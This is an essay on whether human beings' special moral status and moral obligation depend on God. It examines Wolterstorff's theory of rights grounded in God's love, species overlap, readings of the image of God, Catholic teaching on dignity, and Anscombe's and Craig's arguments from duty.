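# Religious grounds for human exceptionalism and whether ethics can stand without a moral authority

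## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Human exceptionalism is the view that every human being has a higher moral status than any other animal. Judaism, Christianity and Islam have long taught a version of it, in which God made human beings for a special place in creation. Many believers also claim that people have real moral duties only because God imposes them. Secular philosophers deny that worth and duty depend on God. They disagree about what worth and duty depend on instead, and some conclude that human beings do not outrank other animals. This question of rank affects whether people may farm and kill animals, and what they owe to human beings whose minds are no more developed than an animal's.

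The two religious claims often appear together. Daily Citizen's *The Moral Law and Human Exceptionalism*, an undated article from the news service of the American evangelical organisation Focus on the Family, replies to the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who had objected in the magazine *Aeon* to farming insects by the trillion. Sebo argued that insects might be sentient, that is, capable of experiences that feel good or bad, so people should err on the side of sparing them. The article's writer, Kennedy Unthank, asks why a capacity for pain should make killing wrong, and what Sebo could tell someone who disagreed. Unthank holds that a secular thinker can appeal only to majority opinion or the government, and he rejects both because either can approve of slavery or genocide. He argues that an objective moral law needs a lawgiver above humanity, and that this lawgiver is God. Because God declares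 in Genesis that he made human beings in his image and set them over the other creatures, Unthank concludes that a human being is "infinitely more valuable than any other creature". He still condemns cruelty to animals, but he accepts eating them because God permitted it.

Even if a moral law needs a lawgiver, it does not follow that humans rank above other animals, because a lawgiver could command equal concern for both. To conclude that humans are superior, Unthank also needs the premise that Genesis accurately records the lawgiver's view, which the argument from moral law cannot establish.

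### Two arguments, premise by premise

The case is stronger as two separate arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* gives short versions of both, one from human dignity and one from obligation. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument from worth runs:

1. Every human being has a worth greater than that of any other animal.
2. Such worth needs a ground: some property or relation that all human beings have, that no other animal has, and that is weighty enough to explain the difference.
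3. Nothing in human beings themselves, or in their dealings with one another, meets all three conditions.
4. A relation to God, such as bearing God's image or being the object of God's love, does meet them.
5. So the special worth of human beings comes from God.

The conditions in the second premise come from *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization*, by the Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff (2009). Wolterstorff deliberately makes them demanding. The ground must place every human being above every animal, however far that person falls short of the usual human excellences.

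The argument from duty runs:

1. Some acts are obligatory or wrong for everyone, whatever any person or society thinks of them.
2. An obligation of that kind exists only if someone with authority over everyone imposes it.
3. No individual, majority or government has such authority.
4. God has it.
5. So moral obligations come from God.

Defenders of this second argument usually develop it through divine command theory, the view that acts are morally obligatory or wrong because God commands or forbids them. A person can accept one argument without the other. Wolterstorff, for example, defends the argument from worth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the critics of divine command theory.

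Both arguments can also lead to opposite conclusions. A theist who is sure that duties are real may infer that God exists, while an atheist who accepts that duties would need God may infer that there are no duties. J. L. Mackie and Friedrich Nietzsche both reasoned more or less like this atheist about objective morality, so some nonbelievers also find the link between God and morality plausible. Wolterstorff claims less than either the theist or the atheist. He holds that theism has the resources to ground the rights of all human beings and that no secular theory yet does, but he says this does not establish that theism is true.

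### The biblical texts

The fourth premise of the argument from worth rests on a few biblical passages. In the translation of Genesis 1:26-30 published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), God makes human beings in his image, gives them dominion (rule) over the other creatures, and provides plants as food for both people and animals. In Genesis 9:2-6, after the flood, God lets people eat animals, but not meat with blood still in it, and forbids the shedding of human blood because he made human beings in his image. Psalm 8 praises God for crowning human beings with glory and putting everything under their feet. In Matthew 12:11-12, Jesus argues that if people will lift a sheep out of a pit on the sabbath, they may surely do good to a person that day, since a person is worth far more than a sheep.

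Genesis 9 supports the argument most directly, because it ties the image of God to a ban on killing people within a few lines of allowing them to kill animals. The notes the USCCB prints with Genesis 1 connect the two chapters by treating the image as an expression of both the value human beings have in themselves and their task of ruling. Theologians disagree about what the image consists of and how much dominion allows people to do.

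Belief in human superiority does not depend on these texts. Ruse (2021), in *The Status of Humans*, finds it in Buddhism, which has no creator God but ranks rebirth as an animal below rebirth as a human. He also finds it in Aristotle and in the atheist biologist Richard Dawkins, who cites a measure of brain size corrected for body size on which humans score 7 and hippos 0.3. Having a larger brain for one's body size does not establish that one's interests count for more. Still, the first premise of the argument from worth has many secular supporters, which is why so much of the dispute concerns the third.

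### Status, agents and patients

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it counts morally, at least a little, for its own sake and not only for the sake of others. A parked car has no moral status, so someone who scratches it may wrong the owner but cannot wrong the car. *Moral Status* defines the term more narrowly. On its account, a being has moral status when it has interests and moral agents have obligations, based on those interests, about how to treat it. Jones (2022) explains interests by contrasting humans and dogs with rocks and teddy bears. There is something it is like to be a human or a dog, and their lives can go better or worse for them.

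Philosophers who think that moral status comes in degrees call the highest degree full moral status. Its main element is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, which normally holds even when doing so would save several others. Human exceptionalism allows that animals have some moral status. Someone can think that every human being ranks above every pig and still think that hurting a pig for fun wrongs the pig.

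A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral claims and act on them, and so can do wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both, and a newborn is only a patient. (The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan kept the word "patient" for beings that are not also agents, as *Moral patienthood* records, but the broader usage is simpler.) A newborn has moral claims without being able to recognise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* rejects the argument that only human beings can have moral claims because only they can recognise them. Some other animals may also be moral agents, and the same encyclopedia's *Animal Normativity* treats this as an open field of research.

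Unthank opens by asking whether readers would save their own dog or a human stranger, and suggests that the answer may show how they see the value of human beings. The answer shows less than that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's moral status from the strength of the reasons for saving it. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. Anyone who agrees has a reason to save the stranger even if the dog has equal moral status. An owner who saves the dog may be acting out of attachment, much as a parent saves her own child first without thinking that other children matter less.

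### Ground, knowledge and motive

The ground of a moral claim is the fact that makes it true. How people come to know it is true and what moves them to act on it are separate matters. Much argument between believers and atheists makes no progress because one side is talking about grounds and the other about conduct.

An atheist who gives a kidney to a stranger does not refute the claim that goodness depends on God. She knows that she is doing good, acts from sympathy, and would think it silly to bring God into the matter. But the claim concerns what makes her gift good, and she could be wrong about that while acting admirably. Similarly, people drank water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H2O. Robert Adams, an influential modern defender of divine command theory, holds that moral obligations are God's commands in the same way that water is H2O, though the phrases "moral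 obligations" and "God's commands" differ in meaning.

In *The Indispensability of Theological Meta-Ethical Foundations for Morality*, the evangelical philosopher William Lane Craig (1997) grants that atheists often live good lives, and sometimes better lives than believers do. He also grants that they can recognise moral truths, and that an atheist who accepts the value of human beings could work out a system of ethics that a theist would largely share. But he denies that anything would make those truths true if there were no God. Morriston (2011), a critic of Craig's argument, agrees in *God and the ontological foundation of morality* that this denial is central to it.

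Theists blur the distinction as well. Unthank asks what incentive anyone has to submit to a morality that may change in ten years. Craig argues that without a final judgement it would be foolish to sacrifice oneself for another person. Both points are about motivation. If fear of judgement makes people behave better, belief in God is useful, but it could still be false. Wolterstorff worries that respect for severely impaired people may erode as belief in God declines. This is also a worry about what people will come to believe and do, and it could prove correct even if impaired people's worth had a good secular ground that few people understood.

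### Species overlap and five cases

The third premise of the argument from worth rests mainly on species overlap, the fact that some human beings have mental capacities no greater than those of some animals. The table lists five cases that illustrate this overlap, sorted by the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan of life, which Wolterstorff discusses.

| Case | Sentient | Can plan a life | Belongs to a species whose healthy adults can |
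|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| An adult with advanced dementia | Yes | No longer | Yes |
| A person born with profound cognitive impairment | Yes | Never | Yes |
| A chimpanzee | Yes | No, but can act for reasons to some extent | No |
| A pig | Yes | No | No |

The person with profound impairment is the hardest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that some disability scholars find comparisons with animals unnecessary and offensive. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that any actual human being wholly lacks self-consciousness and practical reason. McMahan replies that these capacities emerge gradually in early development, and that in some people development very probably stops before they appear. Even if he is right, nobody can be confident about a particular person, because tests can miss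 unusual and nonverbal forms of thought. The argument therefore uses a hypothetical person who never has the capacity in question. Dementia raises the separate question of whether someone can keep a status after losing the capacity that gave it to them.

Primatologists testified that chimpanzees can plan and have a sense of their own past and future. They did so for the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that went to court in New York to seek legal personhood for chimpanzees. The pig stands for the animals that people eat, and the comparison relies only on its ability to suffer.

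Wolterstorff's own search for a secular ground shows how the overlap causes trouble. He starts with the capacity to act for reasons, but chimpanzees seem to have some of it, so it does not single out human beings. Requiring the capacity to plan a life excludes chimpanzees, but it also excludes newborns, adults with dementia and people with profound impairments. Counting those who once had the capacity includes adults with dementia, and counting those who will have it on maturing includes newborns. To include people with profound impairments, the requirement must become membership of a species whose properly formed adults can plan a life. Wolterstorff argues that this property is too slight to confer much worth, and that the chimpanzee's actual ability to act for reasons is more impressive. That last step is a judgement about what is impressive, and a reader who thinks that belonging to humankind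 matters a great deal need not share it.

This is usually called the problem of marginal cases, and Bauer and Svolba use that name when they put the problem to people who base human status on rationality. *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* says the name encourages confusion about what the argument proves, and also directs the argument at attempts to justify human priority by special relations. Strictly, the overlap proves only that no proposed mental capacity belongs to all human beings and to no other animal. That alone does not show that a pig or a newborn matters. Philosophers draw three different conclusions from the overlap, depending on what else they believe.

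Wolterstorff concludes that human worth must come from God. He also uses the overlap against some theologians, arguing that if bearing the image of God meant being rational or fit to rule, people with profound impairments would not bear it. He bases worth instead on God's redemptive love, which he takes to be permanent, equal for all human beings, and independent of their capacities. This love supports exceptionalism only if God does not extend it to pigs, which the overlap does not show.

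Other philosophers conclude only that the secular side needs a better ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that no existing account fully secures what it calls the commonsense view, on which infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and most animals do not. But an unsolved problem is weak evidence that no solution exists, and Wolterstorff himself accepts that one may be found. Some defenders of human equality, such as Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas, see no need to wait for one. They hold that people can be surer that all human beings are equal, and rank above other animals, than of any argument to the contrary.

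Singer gives up the first premise. If the person with profound impairment and the chimpanzee do not differ in any morally relevant way, then ranking one above the other is speciesism, giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species, and human exceptionalism is false. Craig accepts much of this reasoning. If human beings are purely material animals, he writes, there is no reason to think them objectively more valuable than rats. He takes this as a reason to reject naturalism, while Singer keeps naturalism and asks people to change how they treat animals. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, places such demands in a longer history in which philosophers have gradually corrected two errors at the same time. Many used to think that only rational agents have moral standing and that only vertebrates can be sentient, but many now accept that sentience is enough for moral standing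 and that many invertebrates can be sentient.

Giving up exceptionalism does not settle where to draw the line for moral status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* stresses that sentience and intelligence both come in degrees, so a theory has to justify how much of the property is enough as well as why the property counts. A person who learns that no capacity separates the chimpanzee from the human being with profound impairment could, to be consistent, either stop experimenting on the chimpanzee or start to doubt the protections of the human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second possibility "philosophical blowback" from debates about animals and abortion, in which most participants had not set out to discuss disabled people.

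## Human worth as a gift from God

Believers who trace the special worth of human beings to God most often point to the statement in Genesis that humans were made in God's image. Genesis does not define this image, and theologians have understood it as a capacity such as reason, the role of God's representative on earth, or a relationship with God. Which beings bear the image depends on the interpretation.

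### Three readings of the image of God

| Case | Capacity: can reason | Role: God appointed it to represent him | Relationship: God calls it into communion with him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| An adult with advanced dementia | No longer | Yes | Yes |
| A person born with profound cognitive impairment | Never | Yes | Yes |
| A chimpanzee | To some extent | No | Usually thought not |
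| A pig | No | No | Usually thought not |

According to Ballard's *Incarnational Human Dignity* (2024), many theologians have traditionally held the capacity reading. It is appealing because a mind that can understand the world does seem to distantly resemble a mind that made it. But it fails all three human cases in the table, and it implies that the chimpanzee bears more of the image than the newborn does. Replacing reason with another capacity does not help because, Ballard thinks, any capacity a theologian picks will be ruined in some human being.

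If people have special worth because they bear God's image, and they bear it because they can reason, then their worth still rests on their ability to reason. The appeal to God explains how they came to have that ability, but not why a person who lacks it would have special worth. It therefore leaves the problem of species overlap, which it was supposed to solve. Redmond (2017) points out in *Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights* that a theist who rejects secular theories because some human beings cannot reason must also reject the appeal to God's image, if bearing the image requires reason.

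One way out is to locate the capacity in the soul instead of the brain. Vallier (2023), in *Human rights and divine holiness*, takes the image of God to be the capacity to love, which in his account combines reason, free choice and consciousness. He assumes that human beings have immaterial souls, and that a soul keeps its powers even when the body cannot express them. If so, brain damage leaves the capacity to love intact, and all three human cases qualify. But if a soul can have powers that never show in behaviour, the behaviour of a chimpanzee or a pig cannot prove that the animal lacks them. Vallier therefore needs some other reason, from scripture or metaphysics, to hold that God gave such souls only to human beings.

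On the role reading, God appointed human beings to represent him and to rule over other creatures. Ballard reports that many theologians and biblical scholars now favour some version of this reading. Its advantage is that people can hold an office without being able to carry out its duties. Henry VI became king of England before his first birthday, and other people governed for him. Similarly, a person with profound impairment could hold the office God gave to human beings. Wolterstorff's objection that people with severe impairments are not fit to rule therefore does not apply to this version, which does not require fitness.

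The role reading also has gaps. In Genesis, God gives dominion to human beings together, which does not by itself show that each person holds the office. It is also unclear why an office should protect its holder from being killed or used. Perhaps an attack on God's representative insults God, but then the reason not to attack concerns God more than the person attacked. Ballard finds the reading promising and says that philosophers have done surprisingly little to develop it.

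Pope Leo XIV gives the relationship reading in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026 on the human person and artificial intelligence. Leo writes that God wills every person to enter into communion with God, with other people and with creation. He describes human dignity as a gift from God that does not depend on anyone's abilities, wealth, position or choices.

Someone with profound impairment may be unable to know God or respond to him, so if the image of God required a response, this reading would exclude the same people as the capacity reading. Leo avoids this by making the image depend only on God, who calls people whether or not they can answer. But this makes animals harder to exclude, because a pig's inability to respond then cannot explain why God does not call it. In Genesis 9, God makes his covenant after the flood with the animals as well as with Noah's family. A believer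 can say that the animals' relationship with God is a lesser one, but would have to learn that from revelation.

### Dignity in current Catholic teaching

*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, combines several of these ideas. Pope Francis approved it after five years of drafting. It distinguishes four meanings of dignity.

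Ontological dignity is the worth a person has simply by existing and being willed, created and loved by God. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so someone who commits terrible crimes can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions. Extreme poverty forces people to live in an undignified way, but it does not make them worth less. Existential dignity concerns how people experience their own lives. Serious illness, addiction or violence at home may make them feel that their lives are not dignified. Leo XIV repeats this division and says that moral, social and existential dignity can increase or diminish, but no sin, failure or humiliation can reduce ontological dignity. Only ontological dignity bears on human exceptionalism, so the fact that some people behave or live much better than others is no objection to it.

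To explain ontological dignity, the Dicastery uses a classical definition of a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature". This definition depends on the kind of being someone is, whatever that individual can currently do, so an unconscious woman and an unborn child both have a rational nature. The Dicastery denies that the image of God refers to the soul's intellectual abilities. The only condition it accepts for dignity is membership of the human species. It opposes replacing "human dignity" with "personal dignity", where a person means someone capable of reasoning, because the change would leave out the unborn, dependent old people and people with mental disabilities.

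The Dicastery argues that if dignity depended on ability, it would be conditional, and arbitrary judgements could decide who had it. That is a good reason to want dignity to be unconditional, but it does not show that dignity is unconditional. Wolterstorff, a Protestant, still asks why a rational nature should matter so much in a person who will never be able to reason.

The Dicastery also gives three reasons from Christian faith: God's love imprinted his image on every person, body and soul; God confirmed human dignity by living a human life in Jesus; and God calls people to eternal fellowship with him. Leo calls dignity infinite because God's love, which calls people to friendship with him, is infinite and unconditional. Infinite love does not obviously make its object infinitely worthy, since people can love things far more than those things deserve. The claim that being loved by God changes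 what someone is worth therefore needs a separate argument, which Wolterstorff tries to supply.

Dignity can be both intrinsic, as the Dicastery calls it, and a gift, as Leo calls it, if God gives people their worth in the act of creating them. In that case, no human being exists before having worth, and no other human being can grant it or take it away.

A harder question is whether the Church can say that human rights need God and also, as the Dicastery does, that human dignity is "fully recognizable even by reason alone". Leo, following Francis, likewise writes that people who use reason to examine human nature seriously can discover values that apply to everyone, because these values derive from human nature.

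People can recognise a moral truth without knowing its ground, so reason could recognise human dignity even if that dignity is a gift from God. The Dicastery adds that faith helps reason to see dignity properly. It quotes Benedict XVI, who blamed the slave trade and the totalitarian ideologies of the twentieth century on misuses of reason that religion could have corrected. Christians defended the slave trade as well as fighting it, which makes it an awkward example, but his point is also about how people come to know their duties.

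If reason finds the basis of everyone's rights in human nature, then human nature grounds those rights, and God's part is to have made it. For a believer, rights would then depend on God only in the way that everything else he created does. Replying to Wolterstorff in *What Human Rights Are There–if Any–and Why?*, Endicott (2010) asks whether God's love gives people their worth or implies that they already have it. If God has a reason to love people, given what he made them to be, then that reason is enough to ground their rights, and non-believers can partly see it. Endicott, who writes from within Christianity, concludes that a sound explanation of human rights "need not mention God". But if worth comes only from God's act of loving, then people who do not believe in a loving God cannot understand it, and the Church is wrong that reason can find the basis of everyone's rights.

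The Catholic texts fit the first option better. They make God the source of human worth, but they offer little support for the claim that an atheist has no ground for human rights. Some theists think this gives God too small a role. Vallier objects to natural law theories, which ground rights in human nature, because in them God explains rights only indirectly.

### Wolterstorff's argument from rights to God's love

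Wolterstorff gives God a larger part. He argues that God's love itself gives people the worth on which their rights depend. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A right is a legitimate claim to some good way of being treated by others, and whoever denies it to the right-holder wrongs them.
2. People have such a claim when treating them otherwise would not befit their worth. Rights are what respect for worth requires.
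3. A human right is one for which the only worth a person needs is the worth of being human.
4. So if there are human rights, every human being has a worth that makes some ways of treating them unfitting.
5. Something must account for this worth. All human beings must have it, only human beings may have it, and it must explain why they have the worth.
6. No capacity does this, and neither does human nature.
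7. God's love for every human being does.

Wolterstorff illustrates the first three steps with everyday examples. He would enjoy sleeping in the Lincoln bedroom at the White House, but nobody wrongs him by not inviting him. Anyone who stopped him from strolling on the Washington Mall would wrong him. A teacher who dislikes a student and gives her first-rate paper a C minus treats her as having less worth than she has as its writer. Her right to a good mark is not a human right, because she had to earn it, whereas nobody has to earn the right not to be tortured.

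The argument leads to God only if its second step is correct and rights depend on worth in the way Wolterstorff says. Many philosophers hold instead that rights protect important interests. They can explain the right not to be tortured by what torture does to the victim, without first having to find a worth that all human beings share and all other animals lack.

Redmond gives a separate reason for each condition in the fifth step. Being human is enough for having human rights, so every human being must have whatever grounds those rights. Only human beings have the full set of human rights, so only they can have the ground. The ground must also make sense of the thought that even people with severe cognitive impairments have a worth that rules out certain ways of treating them. Wolterstorff allows that animals may share some of these rights, but in a later chapter, which Wollen quotes in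 *Does God Ground Human Rights?*, he gives an example of one they do not share, a right to a certain level of medical and nursing care to preserve life. A reader who doubts that species makes a difference to such claims will not accept the condition that only human beings have the ground.

Wolterstorff rejects capacities as the basis of human worth because some animals match or exceed some humans in them. This objection does not apply to human nature, which every human being has, so he rejects it for a different reason. He imagines two neighbours who own the same admirable model of car, one in perfect order and the other wrecked beyond repair. Nobody would advise the second neighbour to keep the wreck under a dust cover and admire it for its design, because it is worth only its value as scrap. Likewise, he argues, the nobility of human nature does not explain the worth of someone in whom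 that nature is badly damaged.

If the Catholic definition of a person has to explain human worth by itself, this analogy counts against it as much as against secular theories. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because a car has value when people can use it or admire it, and they can do neither with a wreck. A person with profound impairment can enjoy music and company and can suffer, so her life can go well or badly for her. Her worth need not depend on being a good example of a design. The analogy does show that belonging to an impressive kind is not obviously enough to give something worth, so anyone who bases human worth on human nature has to explain what else contributes to it.

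In *Justice* (2008), Wolterstorff stresses that the last step is a conditional claim that human rights have a ground if God loves every human being equally and permanently. The blog post *Wolterstorff on Rights Grounded in Respect of Worth 3.2.7* (2009) calls it surprising that he does not argue that the condition holds. The conditional claim is still worth testing, because God's love might not ground human rights even if God does love everyone this way.

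### From attachment to friendship

Redmond, following Wolterstorff, argues that not every kind of love gives its object worth. Someone who loves a thing because it is attractive is responding to worth it already has. Benevolence can improve a person's life, but the improvement comes from what the benevolent person does. For example, a meal helps a hungry man whether or not the cook loves him.

In his book, Wolterstorff settled on a third kind of love, love as attachment. His example is a boy called Nathan who loves a stuffed animal. Nathan knows that it is ugly and that other toys are nicer, but he has bonded with this one. On this account, God's love for human beings does not depend on their being admirable, so it can reach people who have lost every capacity that others admire.

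In *God's Velveteen Rabbit*, Weithman (2009) questions whether Wolterstorff's theory can explain why violating a right wrongs the person who has it. If a visitor tears Nathan's toy apart, the visitor wrongs Nathan, not the toy. By the same reasoning, a torturer would wrong God, who is attached to the victim, and the theory would not yet have explained why the torturer wrongs the victim. Wolterstorff had quoted John Calvin's remark that nobody can injure his brother without wounding God. That may well be true, but it explains only how the torturer wrongs God, and according to the first step of the argument, a right belongs to the person it protects.

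Richard Bernstein was another early critic of the attachment account, which Wolterstorff eventually gave up. According to Redmond, Wolterstorff now concedes that God's attachment explains only why harming a human being may wrong God. A second weakness is that nothing about a pig would prevent God from becoming attached to it, since Nathan's toy needs no merit to be loved in this way. The account could exclude animals only if God happened not to be attached to them.

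Wolterstorff revises his account to base human worth on God's desire for friendship. Suppose a good and beloved monarch is lonely and decides to befriend a few of his subjects, who feel honoured. Someone he has not chosen then says sarcastically to one of them, "Big deal!" This snubs the new friend, who has a right to be angry. Wolterstorff infers that an honour creates new ways to wrong a person, and that it can do so only by changing the person's worth. If God always wants to be friends with every human being, then every human being has the same permanent honour and the worth that comes with it. The revised account at least identifies the right victim, since the person wronged is now the friend.

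### Does an honour change what someone is worth?

Redmond doubts that the monarch's friendship raises the subject's worth. In his version of the story, the monarch never wanted the subject, James, as a friend, but James and his acquaintance both believe he did. The acquaintance's "Big deal!" still seems to wrong James in the same way, although nobody has honoured him. Or suppose James is delighted to have won a car, and the acquaintance sneers at that. This also wrongs James, because it shows contempt for something good in his life, but nobody would say the car had raised his worth. Redmond thinks that sneering at the monarch's friendship wrongs James for the same reason. Wolterstorff had himself distinguished what is good in a person's life from what adds to the person's worth, and Redmond suspects him of forgetting the distinction here.

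Redmond admits that his first variation depends on how one counts ways of being wronged. He also claims only to have removed Wolterstorff's reason for thinking that honours bestow worth, so they may still do so. A defender might reply that an honour differs from a car because the monarch's choice reflects something about James. But if the monarch chose James because of what he is like, the choice recognises a worth he already had. If Wolterstorff is right that secular theories fail, and his own theory lacks support, as Redmond argues, then neither theists nor their secular rivals have yet found the ground of human worth.

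Jordan Wessling also objects to the theory, using a dilemma modelled on the Euthyphro dilemma about God's commands. If God must love every human being in the way that gives them worth, then presumably something about human beings ensures that he does. That feature looks like a sufficient source of their worth by itself, so God's love isn't needed to explain it. If God could have done otherwise, then he could have passed over newborns, or everyone with dementia, and they would have had no human rights. But most people who believe in human rights think that torturing a newborn would wrong the child in any possible world.

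The natural reply is that God's loving character guarantees his love, without any special feature of human beings. But a God who loves whatever he creates would love pigs as well. To explain why the love that gives worth goes only to human beings, the theist must cite something about them, which leads back to the first half of the dilemma. According to Wollen, who finds Wessling's case convincing, Wessling considers several replies and argues that they all run into this problem. Vallier makes a related objection to Wolterstorff's theory, writing that on it God's love "floats free from human nature" and so cannot explain why human rights are universal and do not vary.

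Ballard offers a different theory that he thinks escapes the dilemma. Christians believe that God took on human nature in Jesus to redeem the world, and Ballard argues that this honours everyone who has that nature. If Lincoln's pen had broken as he was about to sign the Emancipation Proclamation and he had borrowed yours, you would be proud of it for the rest of your life, even if he had picked your pen at random from several held out to him. In the same way, God's choice of human nature could honour human beings even if he had no special reason for it. Ballard thinks God did have a reason, because human beings, unlike rabbits, need saving from sin. People did not already have to be valuable for God to save them, just as someone may rescue a battered desk from the roadside because of what it will become once sanded and refinished.

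The theory covers newborns and people with severe impairments, because they have human nature, and excludes slugs and radishes. But God might never have become human, and Vallier denies that human rights can depend on an event that might not have happened. This is the second half of Wessling's dilemma. Ballard can soften this objection, because he expects human dignity to have several sources if Christianity is true, including every human being's potential to be perfected by God. Redmond's question about honours also remains. The honour gave the owner of the pen a good story to tell, but torturing her would have been just as wrong the day before she received it.

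### Why not crocodiles?

The theory supports human exceptionalism only if God has a good reason to desire friendship with humans but not with other animals. Wolterstorff's reason is that God is rational, and a rational being does not desire friendship with something that cannot be a friend. As Redmond explains the view, humans have the potential for friendship with God because it is in their nature to be persons, and it is not in the nature of crocodiles.

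People with profound impairments seem to be in the same position as the crocodile, since they cannot be friends with God in the relevant way. Wolterstorff replies that God can give them the capacity after death. Wollen argues that an omnipotent God could do the same for an ape, Chunky, by gradually changing her brain until she could know and love him. Even if she were then no longer an ape, Wollen says, she would still be Chunky. Wollen adds that if God could one day be friends with her, he has as much reason to want her friendship now as he has to want that of a human who must also wait for the next life.

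The theist can insist that friendship with God would fulfil an impaired person's nature, while Chunky would need a new nature. Healing someone differs from turning her into another kind of thing, and many people will feel that an impaired human being has lost something that an ordinary ape has not. But this reply relies on human nature to separate human beings from animals, and Wolterstorff had used the example of a wrecked car to argue that human nature, when badly damaged, does not explain great worth. He could say that human nature only makes people suitable for friendship, and that the honour of being chosen gives them their worth. That is consistent, provided he can show that the honour does give them worth, which Redmond disputes.

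Even if God does not want pigs as friends, he could still love them as much as humans in some ways that matter morally. He might want them to live as pigs and not to suffer. Friendship with God would give human beings a worth that pigs lack, but the argument does not establish how much worth pigs have or what respecting it requires.

### Are human rights unavoidably religious?

The American legal scholar Michael Perry makes a broader claim than Wolterstorff's theory of love. *The Morality of Human Rights* (2010), an article defending a secular ground, reports his view that nobody has yet produced a plausible non-religious foundation for human rights, so the idea appears unavoidably religious. Perry worries that liberal democracies where religion is losing its place may be left without the intellectual resources to sustain human rights. Wolterstorff agrees, saying first that an adequate secular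 account is impossible and then, more cautiously, that it seems unlikely after so many failures.

The cautious version is better, since past failures do not rule out a theory nobody has thought of yet. Religious theories have a record of failure too. Wolterstorff has had to withdraw one version of his own theory, and Redmond and Wessling have objected to its replacement.

Human rights may also be religious in their history. Drawing on legal historians, Wolterstorff traces the idea of natural rights to church lawyers of the twelfth century, not to the Enlightenment, where many people place its origin. He thinks Christians recognised such rights long before anyone had a word for them. In a sermon in Antioch in 388 or 389, John Chrysostom told the rich that failing to share their wealth was theft from the poor, and that a poor man's need was the only claim he had to make. Wolterstorff argues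 that if the poor can be victims of theft merely by being in need, they must have a right to what they need. This is good evidence that secular thinkers did not invent the idea. But the origin of an idea does not settle what makes it true, and a person can keep a belief for better reasons than the ones that first led people to it.

The philosopher Richard Rorty argued that, now that a culture of human rights exists, people should stop asking what human worth rests on and work instead on extending their sympathy to all human beings. Wolterstorff replies that sympathy fails where it is most needed. A man who believes that the woman in his power deserves no better will feel nothing for her when he hears her scream, and may even enjoy it. It is also easy to make a whole public despise a group by dwelling on its faults and calling its members lice or cockroaches. People therefore need, he concludes,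 a conviction that every human being has great worth, whatever their faults.

This argument is a strong answer to someone who would rely on sympathy alone, but it concerns what moves people to respect rights. It shows that people need to believe in equal human worth, but they can hold that belief firmly without a theory of where the worth comes from. Wolterstorff adds that even a successful secular theory would probably have less influence on people's imagination and conduct than the thought that whoever wrongs a human being also wrongs God.

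## Moral obligation as God's command

The argument from duty depends most on its second premise, that an obligation can bind everyone only if someone with authority over everyone imposes it. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known defence of a similar premise in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), although she did not use it to argue that God exists.

Many uses of "ought" need no authority. A machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it. But when people say that someone morally ought not to cheat a grocer, they seem to be passing an absolute verdict on the act, like a verdict of guilty. Anscombe explains this meaning historically. Jews, Stoics and Christians believed that divine law required people to live virtuously, so "ought" came to suggest a legal requirement. Many philosophers later stopped believing in divine law but kept the word. She compares them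 to people who still call one another criminals after abolishing and forgetting the criminal courts. "Criminal" would sound as grave as ever but would no longer have a clear meaning.

Anscombe considered several secular replacements for divine law and rejected them all. The norms of a society can be vile. Looking to nature for norms might lead people to eat the weak. Nobody can make laws for himself, because a lawgiver needs power over those subject to the law. She compared calling one's own decision legislation to calling it a vote won by one to nil. A contract binds only those who know they have entered it. Human virtues can set a standard, as a full set of teeth does, but such a standard is no longer a law.

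Lowder (2025), in *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?*, reconstructs the case for grounding moral obligation in God's command as an argument by elimination: moral obligation needs a moral law, the law must have one of six sources, and five of them fail, which leaves God. Lowder objects that the list omits secular theories that base obligations directly on the badness of certain outcomes. According to Njoroge (2018), defenders of the argument must show that obligation makes no sense without a lawgiving agent and that human beings, alone or together, cannot be that agent.

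Anscombe thought ethics was possible without God. She wrote that "you can do ethics without it", meaning without a law conception, and cited Aristotle as proof. Aristotle had no general term for the morally wrong, but he could call an act unjust and a man a scoundrel. She advised secular philosophers to do the same. A court that punishes a man it knows to be innocent acts unjustly whatever the consequences, and a just person will have no part in it. For a believer, divine law adds an obligation to avoid what was already unjust. An atheist who accepts her whole argument therefore loses the notion of moral obligation but can still condemn murder. She admitted that philosophers could not yet explain why a person needs to be just in order to flourish.

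Lowder also objects that if obligation works like law, murder is wrong only because someone has forbidden it. The objection is weaker against Anscombe than it seems, because she holds that murder is unjust before anyone forbids it.

### Craig's argument from duty

William Lane Craig keeps the notion of obligation and infers that there must be a lawgiver. In Reasonable Faith's *Moral Argument*, a lecture from his own organisation, he recalls telling university audiences that nothing has objective value if God does not exist. Students often replied that some things really are right or wrong, and he realised that they had supplied the missing premise of an argument for God. Bass, in *Divine Command Theory without a Divine Commander*, reports a version about duties alone, from a book by Craig and J. P. Moreland:

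1. Without God, nobody would have any objective moral duties.
2. People do have such duties.
3. So God exists.

Craig uses "objective" to mean independent of people's opinions. For example, the Holocaust would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won the war and persuaded everyone that it was right. He defends the first premise by saying that a lion that kills a zebra does not murder it, and by asking who could impose duties on human beings if they too are just animals.

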